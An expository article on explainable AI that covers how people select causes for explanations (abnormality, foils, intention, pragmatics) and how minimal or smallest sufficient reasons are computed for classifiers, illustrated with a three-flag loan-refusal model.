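# Selected Explanations in Explainable AI: Minimality, Abnormality and the Choice of Causes

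## What it means for an explanation to be selected

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people the reasons for a computer system's decisions. Many causes contribute to each decision, whether it is a diagnosis, the label on a photograph or the refusal of a loan, but an explanation includes only one or a few of them. Choosing which of the known causes to include is called *causal selection*.

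Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists had studied causal selection for decades before Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, collected their findings for computer scientists. The survey, first circulated in 2017 and published in a journal in 2019, draws on more than 250 publications and presents four findings that Miller believed most AI researchers did not know. One is that people select explanations "in a biased manner". They rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They choose one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number and treat those as the explanation.

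### Why nobody gives the full list

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs for an experiment on how people imagine events turning out differently. In the story, Mr Jones is driving home when a teenager who has taken drugs hits his car with a truck and kills him. Another psychologist, Denis Hilton, later drew out the story's causal chain. According to Miller, the chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident, though nobody who retells the accident goes through them all.

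Hilton's explanation is that such chains are too large to take in. That is surely part of the reason, but a list of causes also has no natural end. Miller points out that the causes of any physical event can be traced back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops. The list grows further if absences count as causes, such as nobody having taken away the teenager's keys and no red light having delayed Mr Jones a street earlier. Much of a full list would also be useless to the listener, who already knows that cars have engines and usually wants to know why this event happened rather than a particular alternative.

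Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, accept that some AI models may be simple enough to explain without selecting causes, or that a picture might show many causes at once. They argue for selection when a causal chain has more than a handful of links. However, the difficulty of choosing causes already arises in a model with three inputs.

### A refusal with causes to spare

Suppose a lender's model checks applicants for three flags: a recent missed payment (5% of applicants have this flag), high debt (50%) and no collateral (95%). The flags are statistically independent, and the model refuses anyone with at least two. It refuses an applicant who has all three, and she asks why.

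The lender's rule makes a small *causal model*: a set of variables with rules that say how each depends on the others. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose formal treatment of causation Miller recommends to AI researchers, divide the variables into two kinds. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and here they would be whatever in the applicant's life put the flags on her file. Endogenous variables take theirs from other variables, each by a function. Write M, D and C for the missed payment, the debt and the lack of collateral, each equal to 1 when the flag is present, and R for the refusal. Then

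R = 1 if M + D + C ≥ 2, and R = 0 otherwise.

For this applicant the sum is 3, one more than the rule requires for refusal. Without the missed payment the sum would be 2, and the model would still refuse her. The same holds for the debt and for the collateral, so no single flag was necessary. Any two flags are sufficient because they bring the sum to at least 2 whatever the value of the third, but one flag alone is not sufficient.

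With the frequencies above, the rule refuses exactly half of all applicants. About nine in ten of those refusals go to people who have high debt and no collateral but have missed no payments (0.50 × 0.95 × 0.95 = about 45% of all applicants). People with all three flags make up 2.4% of applicants.

Causality is relative to a model, as *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) stresses, so whoever chooses the model has to justify it. For example, a modeller who added a variable for the credit agency's record, from which the lender copied the missed payment, would get a longer list of causes for the same refusal.

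### Three tasks that look alike

Someone who wants to explain the refusal has to find out what causes refusals in general, then decide which events caused this one, and then choose which of those events to mention. People call all three tasks "finding the cause", so the tasks are easy to confuse.

Finding out the causes means learning the rule. An applicant who sees only that the lender turned her down, and perhaps a neighbour too, would have to infer the rule from observation and prior knowledge, while the lender can look it up. Miller likewise points out that an AI program explaining its own decision does not need to guess at hypotheses, because the causes are in the program.

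Knowing the rule is not enough to identify what caused a particular outcome. High debt contributes to many refusals, but an applicant with low debt may be refused because of a missed payment and a lack of collateral. An *actual cause* is an event that did contribute to a particular outcome, whether or not anyone would mention it. In Miller's informal version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, a set of events is an actual cause if it meets three conditions: the events and the outcome both occurred; the outcome would not have occurred if the events had gone some other way; and the set contains nothing irrelevant. For an applicant with all three flags, the missed payment alone fails the second condition, because she would still be refused without it. The missed payment and high debt together meet all three conditions, because removing both flags lowers the sum to 1 and removing only one of them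 would not prevent the refusal. The same is true of the other two pairs.

Hana Chockler and Halpern measure each cause's share in an outcome by its responsibility, defined as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on that cause. For the missed payment N is 1, because if the high debt were cleared, the missed payment would decide the case. Its responsibility is therefore 1/2, and so is that of the debt and that of the missing collateral. No definition based only on the rule and the values can rank one flag above another, because the rule treats the flags alike and the applicant has all of them.

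Completing both tasks therefore still leaves open what to tell her. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) makes the general point that accounts of causation based on what would have happened otherwise usually yield several causes for an outcome, while people typically mention only one. It proposes that people pick the best cause, and judge which is best by how normal things are.

Hilton used two terms that help distinguish selection from the rest of explanation. *Discounting* a cause means coming to doubt that it was one, because a rival hypothesis now looks better. *Backgrounding* a cause means leaving it out of the answer while still holding that it was one. If the applicant learns that the lender never received her debt figures, she should discount the debt. If the lender mentions only the missed payment in its letter, it has backgrounded the debt, which still contributed to the refusal.

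According to Miller, much work in explainable AI identifies causes and stops there. He thinks this is often the easiest part of the problem, since the underlying models give access to causes that researchers already understand. For three flags and a threshold, he is plainly right. His view is harder to accept for the systems that *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes, which have millions of interdependent internal values and a function that may be too complex for anyone to comprehend. Identifying the causes in such systems is still an unsolved problem, and if the list of causes is wrong, the explanation will be wrong even when the selection from it is good.

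### Minimality, completeness and the edge of the model

Which explanation is shortest depends on its purpose. A set of causes is *minimal* for a purpose if removing any cause from it would defeat that purpose. In the original example, any two of the applicant's three flags guarantee the refusal, and she would have to clear two to undo it. These numbers happen to match, but if the lender refused anyone with even one flag, a single flag would guarantee her refusal and she would have to clear all three to undo it. Minimality also does not choose between sets of the same size, such as the three possible pairs of flags in the original example.

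*Completeness* is how much of what contributed to the decision an explanation includes. A letter that mentions only the missed payment is low in completeness. It contains less than any minimal set, since that flag alone would not guarantee the refusal, and removing it would not reverse the decision. A letter that gives all three flags and the rule includes everything the model used. Mittelstadt and colleagues measure completeness differently, as the degree to which one can explain the whole causal chain behind an event and why the event had to happen. By that standard even the longer letter is incomplete, because the chain also includes how the applicant came by her debts and why the lender settled on two flags.

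Their paper also describes the usual scope of requests for AI explanations. People ask about a particular decision or a particular trained model, and the answer needs to cite at most the causal relations among that model's variables. So when the lender's letter says "The missed payment contributed to your refusal", it makes a claim about the model. Whether people who miss payments go on to default is a question about borrowers, and the model may be wrong about it. Even in a single case, the causes in the model can differ from those in the world. If a bank recorded a payment as late by mistake, the applicant missed no payment, but the flag still contributed to her refusal. If she did miss it because she had lost her job, the job loss is a cause in the world, but the model has no variable for it.

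Miller's imagined conversation with an image classifier contains a similar shift. The program labels a picture "spider" because the animal has eight legs. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that nearly all the eight-legged animals in its training data carried that label. This reply traces the rule to how somebody labelled the data rather than to zoology.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

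In 1843 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill denied that there was any principled way to choose one of an event's conditions as its cause. If a man eats a certain dish and dies, people say that the dish caused his death, but his constitution and his state of health that day may have been just as indispensable to it. Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them" and refuse it to the rest (quoted in Summers 2018, *Commonsense causation in the law*). He knew that everyone does this anyway, but saw no scientific ground for it.

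To hold a defendant liable, a court must usually find that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, but far too many causes pass that test. The court therefore also asks whether an intervening act or event removes the liability, and English judges have long said that they use common sense to decide this. Critics find this appeal to common sense evasive, and the legal scholar Jane Stapleton called it "an empty slogan". In their book *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to find the principles behind these common-sense judgments, first in ordinary speech and then in court cases.

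People pick out as the cause either something abnormal, which departs from the usual course of events, or a free and deliberate human act. When a house burns down, people don't say that oxygen caused the fire, though the house could not have burned without it. They blame a short circuit, lightning or a dropped cigarette. But if the fire broke out in a laboratory that takes special care to keep oxygen out, oxygen would be a good answer.

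*Normality* is the degree to which an event is expected, either because it happens often or because it conforms to a rule. An abnormal event is rare or breaks a rule. Hart and Honoré observed that what counts as normal is very often a product of habit, custom or convention. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies their distinction between causes and mere conditions to causal models, where the conditions people leave unmentioned are values much more normal than the alternatives, and causes are quite often somewhat atypical values.

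In the loan example, the principle selects the missed payment. Missing a payment is both rare and a breach of an obligation, so the example alone cannot separate the two senses of "abnormal". Nearly every applicant lacks collateral, so that fact is treated as background, like the oxygen. Among applicants who mostly own houses, the lack of collateral would stand out. This dependence on a comparison group has a drawback. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* acknowledges that a modeller who is free to rank situations by normality can make any claim that one event caused another come out false.

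This only partly answers Mill. In *Causation Outside the Law*, Lipton (1992) reads Hart and Honoré as concerned with selection, not the metaphysics of causation. On that reading, Mill may be right that every condition has an equal claim to be called the cause, and he is wrong only if he thinks the everyday choice among conditions follows no pattern. Lipton also doubts that an explanation must cite something abnormal. It is normal for old people to die, and many die of pneumonia, but the pneumonia still killed them. Hart and Honoré describe a man with an ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer, each supposedly citing what is abnormal from their own point of view. Lipton objects that the parsnips would explain the indigestion even if the man ate them at every meal.

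to tell against a strict rule while leaving a tendency untouched, and a tendency is what Summers claims: he concludes from psychological experiments that both of Hart and Honoré's principles are well founded as descriptions of how people judge.

### What "biased" means

In Miller's thesis, a "biased" choice of explanation is one that leans in predictable directions, not necessarily one that is unfair or mistaken. The philosopher Germund Hesslow inferred that the choice is not arbitrary from the fact that different people select explanations in similar ways. *MoCa* (2023), a comparison of language models with people on causal and moral judgments, lists several biases that researchers have found. People tend to select abnormal events, actions over failures to act, and later events over earlier ones, and their choice also depends on what the person involved knew.

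People's predictable tendency to favour certain causes can help the listener. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models a speaker who must choose which of two causes to cite to a listener who knows only part of the situation, and the most helpful choice matches the one people tend to make. Different selective explanations of the same event can also all be true. Miller quotes the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson on a road death that a physician attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning.

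Some tendencies in how people select explanations mislead them. Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon argue that people explain things by features that come easily to mind, especially the built-in features of the object in front of them. People asked why they fear spiders mention the legs and seldom a parent's fear, although studies find that people with the phobia are more likely to have relatives who share it. The explainer's aims can also distort the selection. Miller observes that a system built to win trust might do better by giving a convincing but less likely explanation than by giving the true cause. A lender that would rather not discuss its collateral rule has a similar reason to write only about the missed payment.

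## How the question and the listener narrow the causes

The applicant with all three flags might ask why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it refused her this year but approved her last year. Each question contrasts the *fact*, which is the outcome that needs explaining, with a *foil*, which is the alternative outcome the questioner has in mind. When we use a counterfactual to test for causes, we remove a cause ("if I had not missed the payment") and work out what would follow, whereas a foil ("rather than approve me") specifies another outcome and leaves open what would have produced it.

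### What a foil removes

The imaginary image classifier in Miller sorts arthropods by a few features, set out in a deliberately simple table:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "fly" and someone asks why it did not choose "beetle". The six legs contributed to the label, but they don't answer the question, because beetles have six legs too. Beetles also have compound eyes, two wings and no stinger, so the answer is the fly's five eyes. If the foil is a bee, the answer is the two wings and the missing stinger, because bees also have five eyes.

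Lipton expressed the principle behind this as his *difference condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. A beetle also has eyes, but not five, so it has nothing that corresponds to the fly's five eyes. An answer can meet the condition without being enough to produce the fact. Bees also have five eyes, so having five eyes is not enough to make an animal a fly. Lipton therefore thought contrastive questions were generally easier to answer than plain ones, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases.

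He also required the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories. A fly differs from a spider in every column of the table except the stinger, so asking "why a fly rather than a spider?" eliminates almost none of the causes.

Hesslow's version compares the case with a group. Someone who asks why an object has a property wants to know why it has the property when the members of some *reference class* do not, and the explanation should select whatever sets the object apart from them. For the refused applicant, the natural reference class is the people the lender approved. With the frequencies given earlier, about nine in ten of them have no collateral and neither of the other flags. Comparing her with them rules out the lack of collateral, like the fly's legs, but leaves both the missed payment and the high debt. Comparing her with any other approved applicant would also leave at least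 two of her three flags, because an approved applicant has at most one. Comparing her with other refused applicants would single out the missed payment, which most of them do not have, but the lender refused them too.

Mittelstadt and colleagues use similar animals to criticise explanation methods that give each feature a single weight. Someone who thinks an animal is a bee because it has six legs and four wings will not change her mind if she learns it has three wings, since a bee can lose one. If it has two, she might decide it is a fly. She would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. How much the wings matter depends on the alternative she is considering, which a single weight per feature cannot show.

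Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people explain by contrast. In a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that Miller describes, one group of participants described robots, and another explained why the robots belonged to a particular category. The first group mentioned more features, while the second concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories. It is less certain that every why-question has a foil, and Van Bouwel and Weber deny it. They think that people who ask out of curiosity often want an unbroken causal chain leading up to the fact, and that people ask for contrasts mainly when something unexpected has happened.

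### What the listener already knows

In Hilton's terms, people discount a cause when it is one of several that could each have produced the event and they come to doubt that it did. They background a cause when it is one of several that were needed together and all occurred. The fly's six legs are backgrounded because they counted towards the label but are not worth mentioning given this foil.

Outside the laboratory, people often have to infer what happened and select which causes to cite at the same time. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) gave 284 participants situations in which they could not observe every variable. Participants inferred the hidden values from the evidence and showed familiar patterns of causal selection, but their preferences among explanations differed in important ways from the predictions. Separate theories of inference and selection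 may therefore not be enough to account for everyday explanation.

An explainer may background a cause because of the foil, but also because the listener already presupposes it. The usual theory for this second case is the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice held that cooperative speakers follow four maxims: they say what they have reason to believe is true (quality), give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), stay relevant (relation) and speak clearly (manner). Citing a discounted cause would break the maxim of quality, while citing a backgrounded one would be truthful but would usually break quantity or relation.

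In an example from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. She doesn't need to add that it was sunny there, because Bob can work that out. Her answer would be poor if Bob already knew about the trip, or if he knew that it had rained in Rome all week.

Citing a cause the listener already knows can still be informative, though. In another of the paper's examples, Bob arrives late, sees that Charlie is cross, and knows that his lateness is one reason. He is wondering whether he also has to apologise for forgetting Charlie's birthday. Alice has time for only a few words and says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew this, but he learns from her answer that the birthday does not matter, because otherwise she would have mentioned it.

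### Deliberate acts and recent events

A cause can stand out because it was intentional, even if it wasn't abnormal. A worwho switches on the same machine every morning does nothing unusual, but anyone asked why the machine is running will probably mention her. Hart and Honoré treated free, deliberate acts as a separate category, and psychologists have since found that people tend to prefer intentional causes to unintentional ones. Miller reports experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which participants rated explanations that cited a purpose more highly when a person had brought something about on purpose rather than by accident. When participants understood an event by its purpose, they cared whether the outcome depended on the cause but not whether the two were physically connected.

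People also tend to name recent causes rather than distant ones. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a criterion that would make this a rule. It favours the cause that "screens off" the other, meaning that once you know about it, the other no longer changes the probability of the outcome. If an arsonist sets fire to a curtain and the curtain sets fire to the house, the criterion favours the burning curtain because it screens off the arsonist's act, but almost everyone would name the arsonist as the cause.

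Hilton, McClure and Sutton examined this conflict in 2010. In chains of purely physical events, people tended to choose the later cause, but when the earlier cause was a deliberate human act, they traced the outcome back through the later cause to that act. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* cites their study among the evidence against van Fraassen's criterion. One plausible reason people trace back to the act is that the outcome depends more reliably on the intention than on any particular physical step, since a determined arsonist whose match goes out will strike another.

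The type of causal chain probably matters too. Hilton and his colleagues distinguish an *unfolding* chain, in which each event brings about the next, from an *opportunity* chain, in which the earlier event only makes the later one possible. Flicking a switch begins an unfolding chain that sends current to a lamp. Installing the switch years before only created the opportunity. Few people would say the lamp is on because of the electrician, even though he installed the switch deliberately.

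Applying this preference to an AI system requires deciding whose intention counts. Some programs store goals and choose actions to reach them. Broekens and colleagues, whose work Miller also describes, had such programs explain an action by its goal, by the condition that made it possible, or by the next action. People preferred the goal when a single action was enough to reach it. In longer sequences, they also valued hearing about the next action. The lender's rule has no goals, and the nearest deliberate act behind the refusal is somebody's decision to set the limit at two flags. An applicant who traces causes back in the usual way may want to know about that decision, but a list of her flags would leave it out.

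### Choosing a cause by what the listener could do with it

Foils and maxims narrow the list of causes, but they give no reason to prefer a rare cause to a common one. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, derives a reason for that preference from the listener's needs.

The derivation starts with what the listener does not know. A thatched house has burned down during a drought. Bob, the listener, knows about the thatch and the drought, but not how they relate to fires. He considers four rules equally likely: thatch alone determines whether there is a fire, drought alone determines it, both are needed (a *conjunctive* structure), or either is enough (a *disjunctive* structure).

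Alice, who knows the true rule, can say "because of the thatch" or "because of the drought". In the model, "because" asserts only that the event was an actual cause, so mentioning the thatch rules out "drought alone" and mentioning the drought rules out "thatch alone". Either statement leaves Bob with three possible rules, so the two are equally informative, but they may not be equally useful. If his own house is thatched and he is wondering whether to replace the roof, hearing about the thatch helps him more, because it rules out the only case in which he could safely keep it.

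Often Alice will not know what Bob plans to do, so the paper has her imagine that he will play a *manipulation game*. He will meet situations in which thatch and drought occur as often as they usually do, and he must pick one of them to change. He scores if the change turns a fire into no fire, or the reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought 60% of the time, independently of the roofs. His chances of success are then:

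| True rule | Changing the thatch | Changing the drought |
|---|---|---|
| Thatch alone | 100% | 0% |
| Drought alone | 0% | 100% |
| Both needed | 60% | 10% |
| Either enough | 40% | 90% |

If both thatch and drought are needed for the outcome, changing the thatch affects it whenever there is a drought, which is 60% of the time. Changing the drought affects it only for the 10% of houses with thatch. If either is enough, changing the thatch matters only when there is no drought, and changing the drought matters for every house without thatch.

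If Alice says "because of the thatch", Bob is left with the first, third and fourth rules, and averaging over them gives him a 67% chance with the thatch and 33% with the drought. If she says "because of the drought", the figures are reversed. Bob will therefore try to change whatever Alice names, so she should name whatever is better to change under the true rule. That is the thatch, the rarer cause, in the conjunctive case and the drought, the more common one, in the disjunctive case. The experiments on people show the same pattern, with rarity strengthening a cause in the conjunctive case (*abnormal inflation*) and weakening it in the disjunctive case (*abnormal deflation*).

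The account also allows for the effort of speaking. Two flatmates, Charlie and Dana, have both drunk Bob's milk, and he wants to confront whoever is responsible. Naming both would help him most, but Alice will name only one if the extra effort of naming both outweighs the benefit to him. If everyone knows that Dana usually takes the milk, Bob loses little when Alice names only Charlie, because he will suspect Dana anyway.

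In the manipulation game, the best flag to name under the lender's rule is the debt, even though the missed payment is much rarer. Changing the debt flag alters the decision whenever an applicant has exactly one of the other two flags, which happens about 90% of the time. The corresponding figure for the missed payment and for the collateral is 50%. But clearing the debt would not help this applicant, who would still have two flags. In its simplest form, the game scores a change across all the situations that might arise, regardless of which one occurred. The paper mentions an alternative that gives weight to the actual situation, and an explanation meant to help a particular person would need something similar.

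### What people infer from the chosen cause

If speakers choose causes in a regular way, listeners should be able to reason backwards from the choice. *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, opens with the example of a flatmate, Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school and is good at only one of them. When she says she got in because she passed anatomy, most people will guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

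The first experiment tested this inference on 154 people, after excluding 56 others who failed checks. Some participants watched two billiard balls pass through barriers, one of which let a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Others watched two employees set off a motion detector on a morning when their boss had told one of them to stay away. The outcome required both events in the conjunctive condition and only one in the disjunctive condition. Participants first chose an explanation themselves, and 89% picked the abnormal cause in the conjunctive condition, compared with 32% in the disjunctive condition. They then learned which cause a fictional participant, Ben, had named and judged whether it was the normal or the abnormal one.

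On a scale from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal), the average answer was 85 in the conjunctive condition and 41 in the disjunctive. Listeners drew a confident conclusion from the explanation when the structure was conjunctive, but only a hesitant one when it was disjunctive, since that average is not far from the midpoint.

In the second experiment, 143 people knew which event was abnormal and had to infer the structure. On a 100-point scale, they leaned towards the conjunctive structure (74) when Ben named the abnormal event and away from it (27) when he named the normal one. Kirfel and colleagues compare these answers with Bayes' rule, using the participants' own choices, in which 87% had picked the abnormal cause in the conjunctive structure and 33% in the disjunctive. If both structures are equally likely beforehand, an abnormal explanation should make the conjunctive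 one 0.87/(0.87 + 0.33) = 72.5% probable, close to what people said. For a normal explanation, the paper gives 27.5%, but this is a slip. The correct figure is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.67), or about 16%, so listeners were more cautious here than Bayes' rule implies.

Eighty of the 143 participants switched from the abnormal cause to the normal one when the structure changed, as the theory predicts, but 44 chose the abnormal cause both times. The answers of those who switched differed by 59 points depending on which event Ben had named, compared with 31 points for those who always chose the abnormal cause. People seem to interpret an explanation partly by considering which one they would have given. The design may have encouraged this, since participants had to choose an explanation before interpreting Ben's.

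Because of these inferences, a lender can mislead an applicant with a letter that contains no false statement. If she knows that missed payments are rare and the letter mentions only her missed payment, she may conclude that it was necessary for the rejection and that the lender would otherwise have approved her. This is false for the applicant with three flags.

### When the system has to guess

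In Miller's imagined dialogue, the user asks why the picture shows a spider "instead of a Beetle", which supplies the foil. Real questions often leave the foil out. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but useless if it was to turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that too.

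Lipton showed that explaining why P rather than not-P amounts to giving all the causes of P, so it does not help to take the foil to be simply that the event did not happen. A system can ask the user what she expected, or try to infer it. Miller suggests that it might use what would normally have happened, or watch the user's gaze and gestures. For a loan, the alternative outcome is easy to guess, but the applicant may be comparing herself with her neighbour, with herself a year ago or with the average customer, and these comparisons can rule out different causes. Some foils are also outside the model. In Miller's example, a user objects that an octopus has eight legs too. The table has no feature that would answer this objection, and the program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods.

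Guessing what the listener believes is harder still. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* assumes in its examples a speaker who knows the true situation perfectly and wants only to help. It also assumes the listener knows which variables exist and is uncertain only about their values and how they are related. This excludes an applicant who has never heard that lenders consider collateral, and the paper acknowledges that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener did not know about.

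Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend interactive methods that let people question and contest a decision. Conversation helps because people can clarify a question that was misunderstood. A system that sends a single letter has to assume in advance which foil the applicant has in mind and what she believes, and she may never learn which question it answered.

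## The smallest set of features that settles a decision

An explainer can also consider only the model and the input, and ignore the listener. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a machine-learning system accept or reject papers, and an author who asks why it rejected hers. One possible answer is that the system rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 point, whatever else the paper contains. This answer mentions only two of what may be many features, and it is correct no matter who asks or what they already know.

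Let f be the model, x the input, and S a set of some of the input's features. S is a *sufficient reason* for the decision if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that has the same values as x on S. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is. Researchers speak of *fixing* the features in S and *freeing* the rest. For the refused applicant, any two of her three flags are sufficient and no single flag is, so each of the three pairs is a minimal sufficient reason.

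### Minimal sets and smallest sets

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, study classifiers that compute the probability of a label and give a positive decision when it reaches a threshold. They convert such a classifier into a decision diagram, a chart of tests that leads to the same decision as the classifier for every input, and compute the minimal sufficient reasons from the diagram. They call these prime-implicant explanations, after the term in logic for a set of conditions that guarantees an outcome but would not if any condition were removed.

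Their running example is a university that admits an applicant when the classifier's probability is at least 50%. The classifier uses four features: work experience, a first application, a pass in the entrance exam, and good grades. An applicant who has all four gets in, and there are three minimal sufficient reasons for it:

| Features fixed | Probability if the remaining features are all unfavourable |
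|---|---|
| Work experience, grades | 91% |
| First application, exam, grades | 61% |
| Work experience, first application, exam | 56% |

Freeing one more feature in any row could take the probability below 50%, so all three sets are minimal. Only the pair is a *smallest* sufficient reason, because no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Much of the literature calls such a set "minimum", which is easy to mix up with "minimal".

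A decision can also have several smallest reasons. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican's voting record, they found 30 minimal sufficient reasons, the two shortest of which had nine votes each. Across all the decisions this classifier can make, there are 506 minimal reasons, each with between nine and 13 votes.

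The same Republican's record has a much shorter explanation if we consider changes only to his yes-votes. He voted yes seven times and could have reversed as many as four of those votes without changing the classifier's prediction, so three are enough to explain it. Shih and colleagues call this a minimum-cardinality explanation, and he has five of them. The nine-vote explanation holds however the other votes change, but a three-vote explanation holds only if the other changes are from yes to no. The length of an explanation therefore depends on which alternatives it has to rule out. For some classifiers, the two approaches give the same result. In the admissions example, where every favourable feature raises the probability, each minimum-cardinality explanation matches a smallest sufficient reason.

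### Removing features one at a time

Converting a classifier into a diagram can take exponential time and space. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) avoids the conversion by starting from the whole input, which is always a sufficient reason, and deleting features from it. The program lets one feature vary and uses a solver to check whether any input that matches the remaining fixed features would get a different decision. If none would, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. The program then moves on to the next feature.

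For this applicant, the program starts with all three flags fixed and might free the missed payment first. The lender refuses everyone with high debt and no collateral, so the program leaves the missed payment out of the explanation. It then frees the debt, which leaves only the lack of collateral fixed. The lender would approve someone with that flag alone, so the program fixes the debt again. Next it frees the collateral flag, but the lender would also approve someone with only high debt, so it fixes that flag again too. The explanation is the high debt and the lack of collateral.

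One pass through the features is enough. The program puts a feature back if the decision could change with that feature free, and freeing more features later can't make that change impossible. The program therefore calls the solver once per feature. But the result depends on the order, because with this rule the explanation omits whichever flag the program frees first. If it had started with the collateral, it would have returned the missed payment and the debt.

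A neural network must first be translated into a form the solver can process. Ignatiev and colleagues used networks whose units output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and they gave each unit an on/off variable to record which case holds. With these variables, the network can be written as a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard optimisation software can search for an input that changes the decision.

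They tried the method on 12 small data sets with 9 to 32 features each, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. With the better of their two solvers, finding a minimal explanation usually took less than a second. On average, the explanation kept 60.5% of the features, ranging from 28.5% on the best data set to 86.7% on the worst. A bank clerk told that eight of a customer's 13 features guaranteed a decision might not find the explanation very selective.

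Images show the effect of removal order most clearly. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell one handwritten digit from another in 784-pixel MNIST images. A minimal explanation took about 53 seconds to compute and contained 64% of the pixels on average, or roughly 500. When the program removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation was the bottom part of the picture. When it began with the pixels farthest from the centre, the explanation lay around the centre. Both explanations are correct, but the researchers concede that the first "may not satisfy some users". Some of the pixels in the explanation of a 1 lie outside the digit, because they must stay dark to rule out a 3.

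Freeing the least important pixels first would help, but the purpose of the explanation is to find out which pixels those are. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls this a circular dependency.

### What it costs to find the smallest set

The deletion algorithm returns a minimal set, which may not be a smallest one. In the admissions example, if it freed the grades first, it would return the other three features instead of the pair. Ignatiev and colleagues use a different procedure to find a smallest set.

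The program keeps a list of ways in which the decision could change. Each entry is the set of features that would differ, and a sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every entry, because otherwise the change in the missed entry would still be possible. A set that meets this condition is called a *hitting set*. The program computes a smallest hitting set for its current list, and the solver checks whether fixing those features guarantees the decision. If not, the solver returns a counterexample, and the features in which it differs from the input become a new entry.

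For the applicant the list starts empty, so the program first tries fixing nothing. The solver might return an approved applicant with no flags, which adds the set of all three flags to the list. The program then tries the missed payment alone, and the solver finds an approved applicant who has only that flag, which adds the pair of debt and collateral. Trying the debt alone and then the collateral alone adds the other two pairs. No single flag is now in every set on the list, so the program tries two flags, finds them sufficient and stops. This takes five questions instead of three, and in bad cases the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

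Given 1,800 seconds per data set, this procedure failed on three of the 12. On the other nine, the smallest explanations contained about 53% of the features on average, compared with about 58% for deletion. On a data set of hepatitis patients with 19 features, the average explanation shrank from 11.4 features to 9.4, while the time per explanation rose from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds. For the handwritten digits, the program found no smallest explanation within an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues doubted that the smaller sets were worth the time.

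Better software would help only so far, because the problem itself is hard. Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard each of four questions is for three kinds of model:

| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
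| Can at most k changes alter the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the free features give a positive decision? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete question, anyone can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer, but nobody knows a method that finds such a proof quickly in every case. For coNP-complete questions, the same is true of "no" answers. For example, a single counterexample proves that a set of features is not sufficient. #P-complete questions ask for a count, and most researchers believe they are harder still.

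Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems with two layers of search. Finding a smallest sufficient set for a network means searching through the possible sets of features and, for each set, through all the inputs that share its feature values. A machine that solved NP problems instantly would still have to do the outer search.

The entry for decision trees is surprising because people usually count trees among the easiest models to understand. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is quick for a tree, so the deletion algorithm also finds a minimal set quickly. The problem is NP-complete because it requires a guarantee that no smaller sufficient set exists.

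Linear models avoid this difficulty because each feature adds its own fixed amount to the score. One can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision, then add them in that order until they settle it. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an algorithm that does this in little more time than it takes to sort the features, and a method for listing all the minimal reasons with polynomial delay between one and the next. The lender's rule is a linear model with three equal weights, so the ranking produces a tie.

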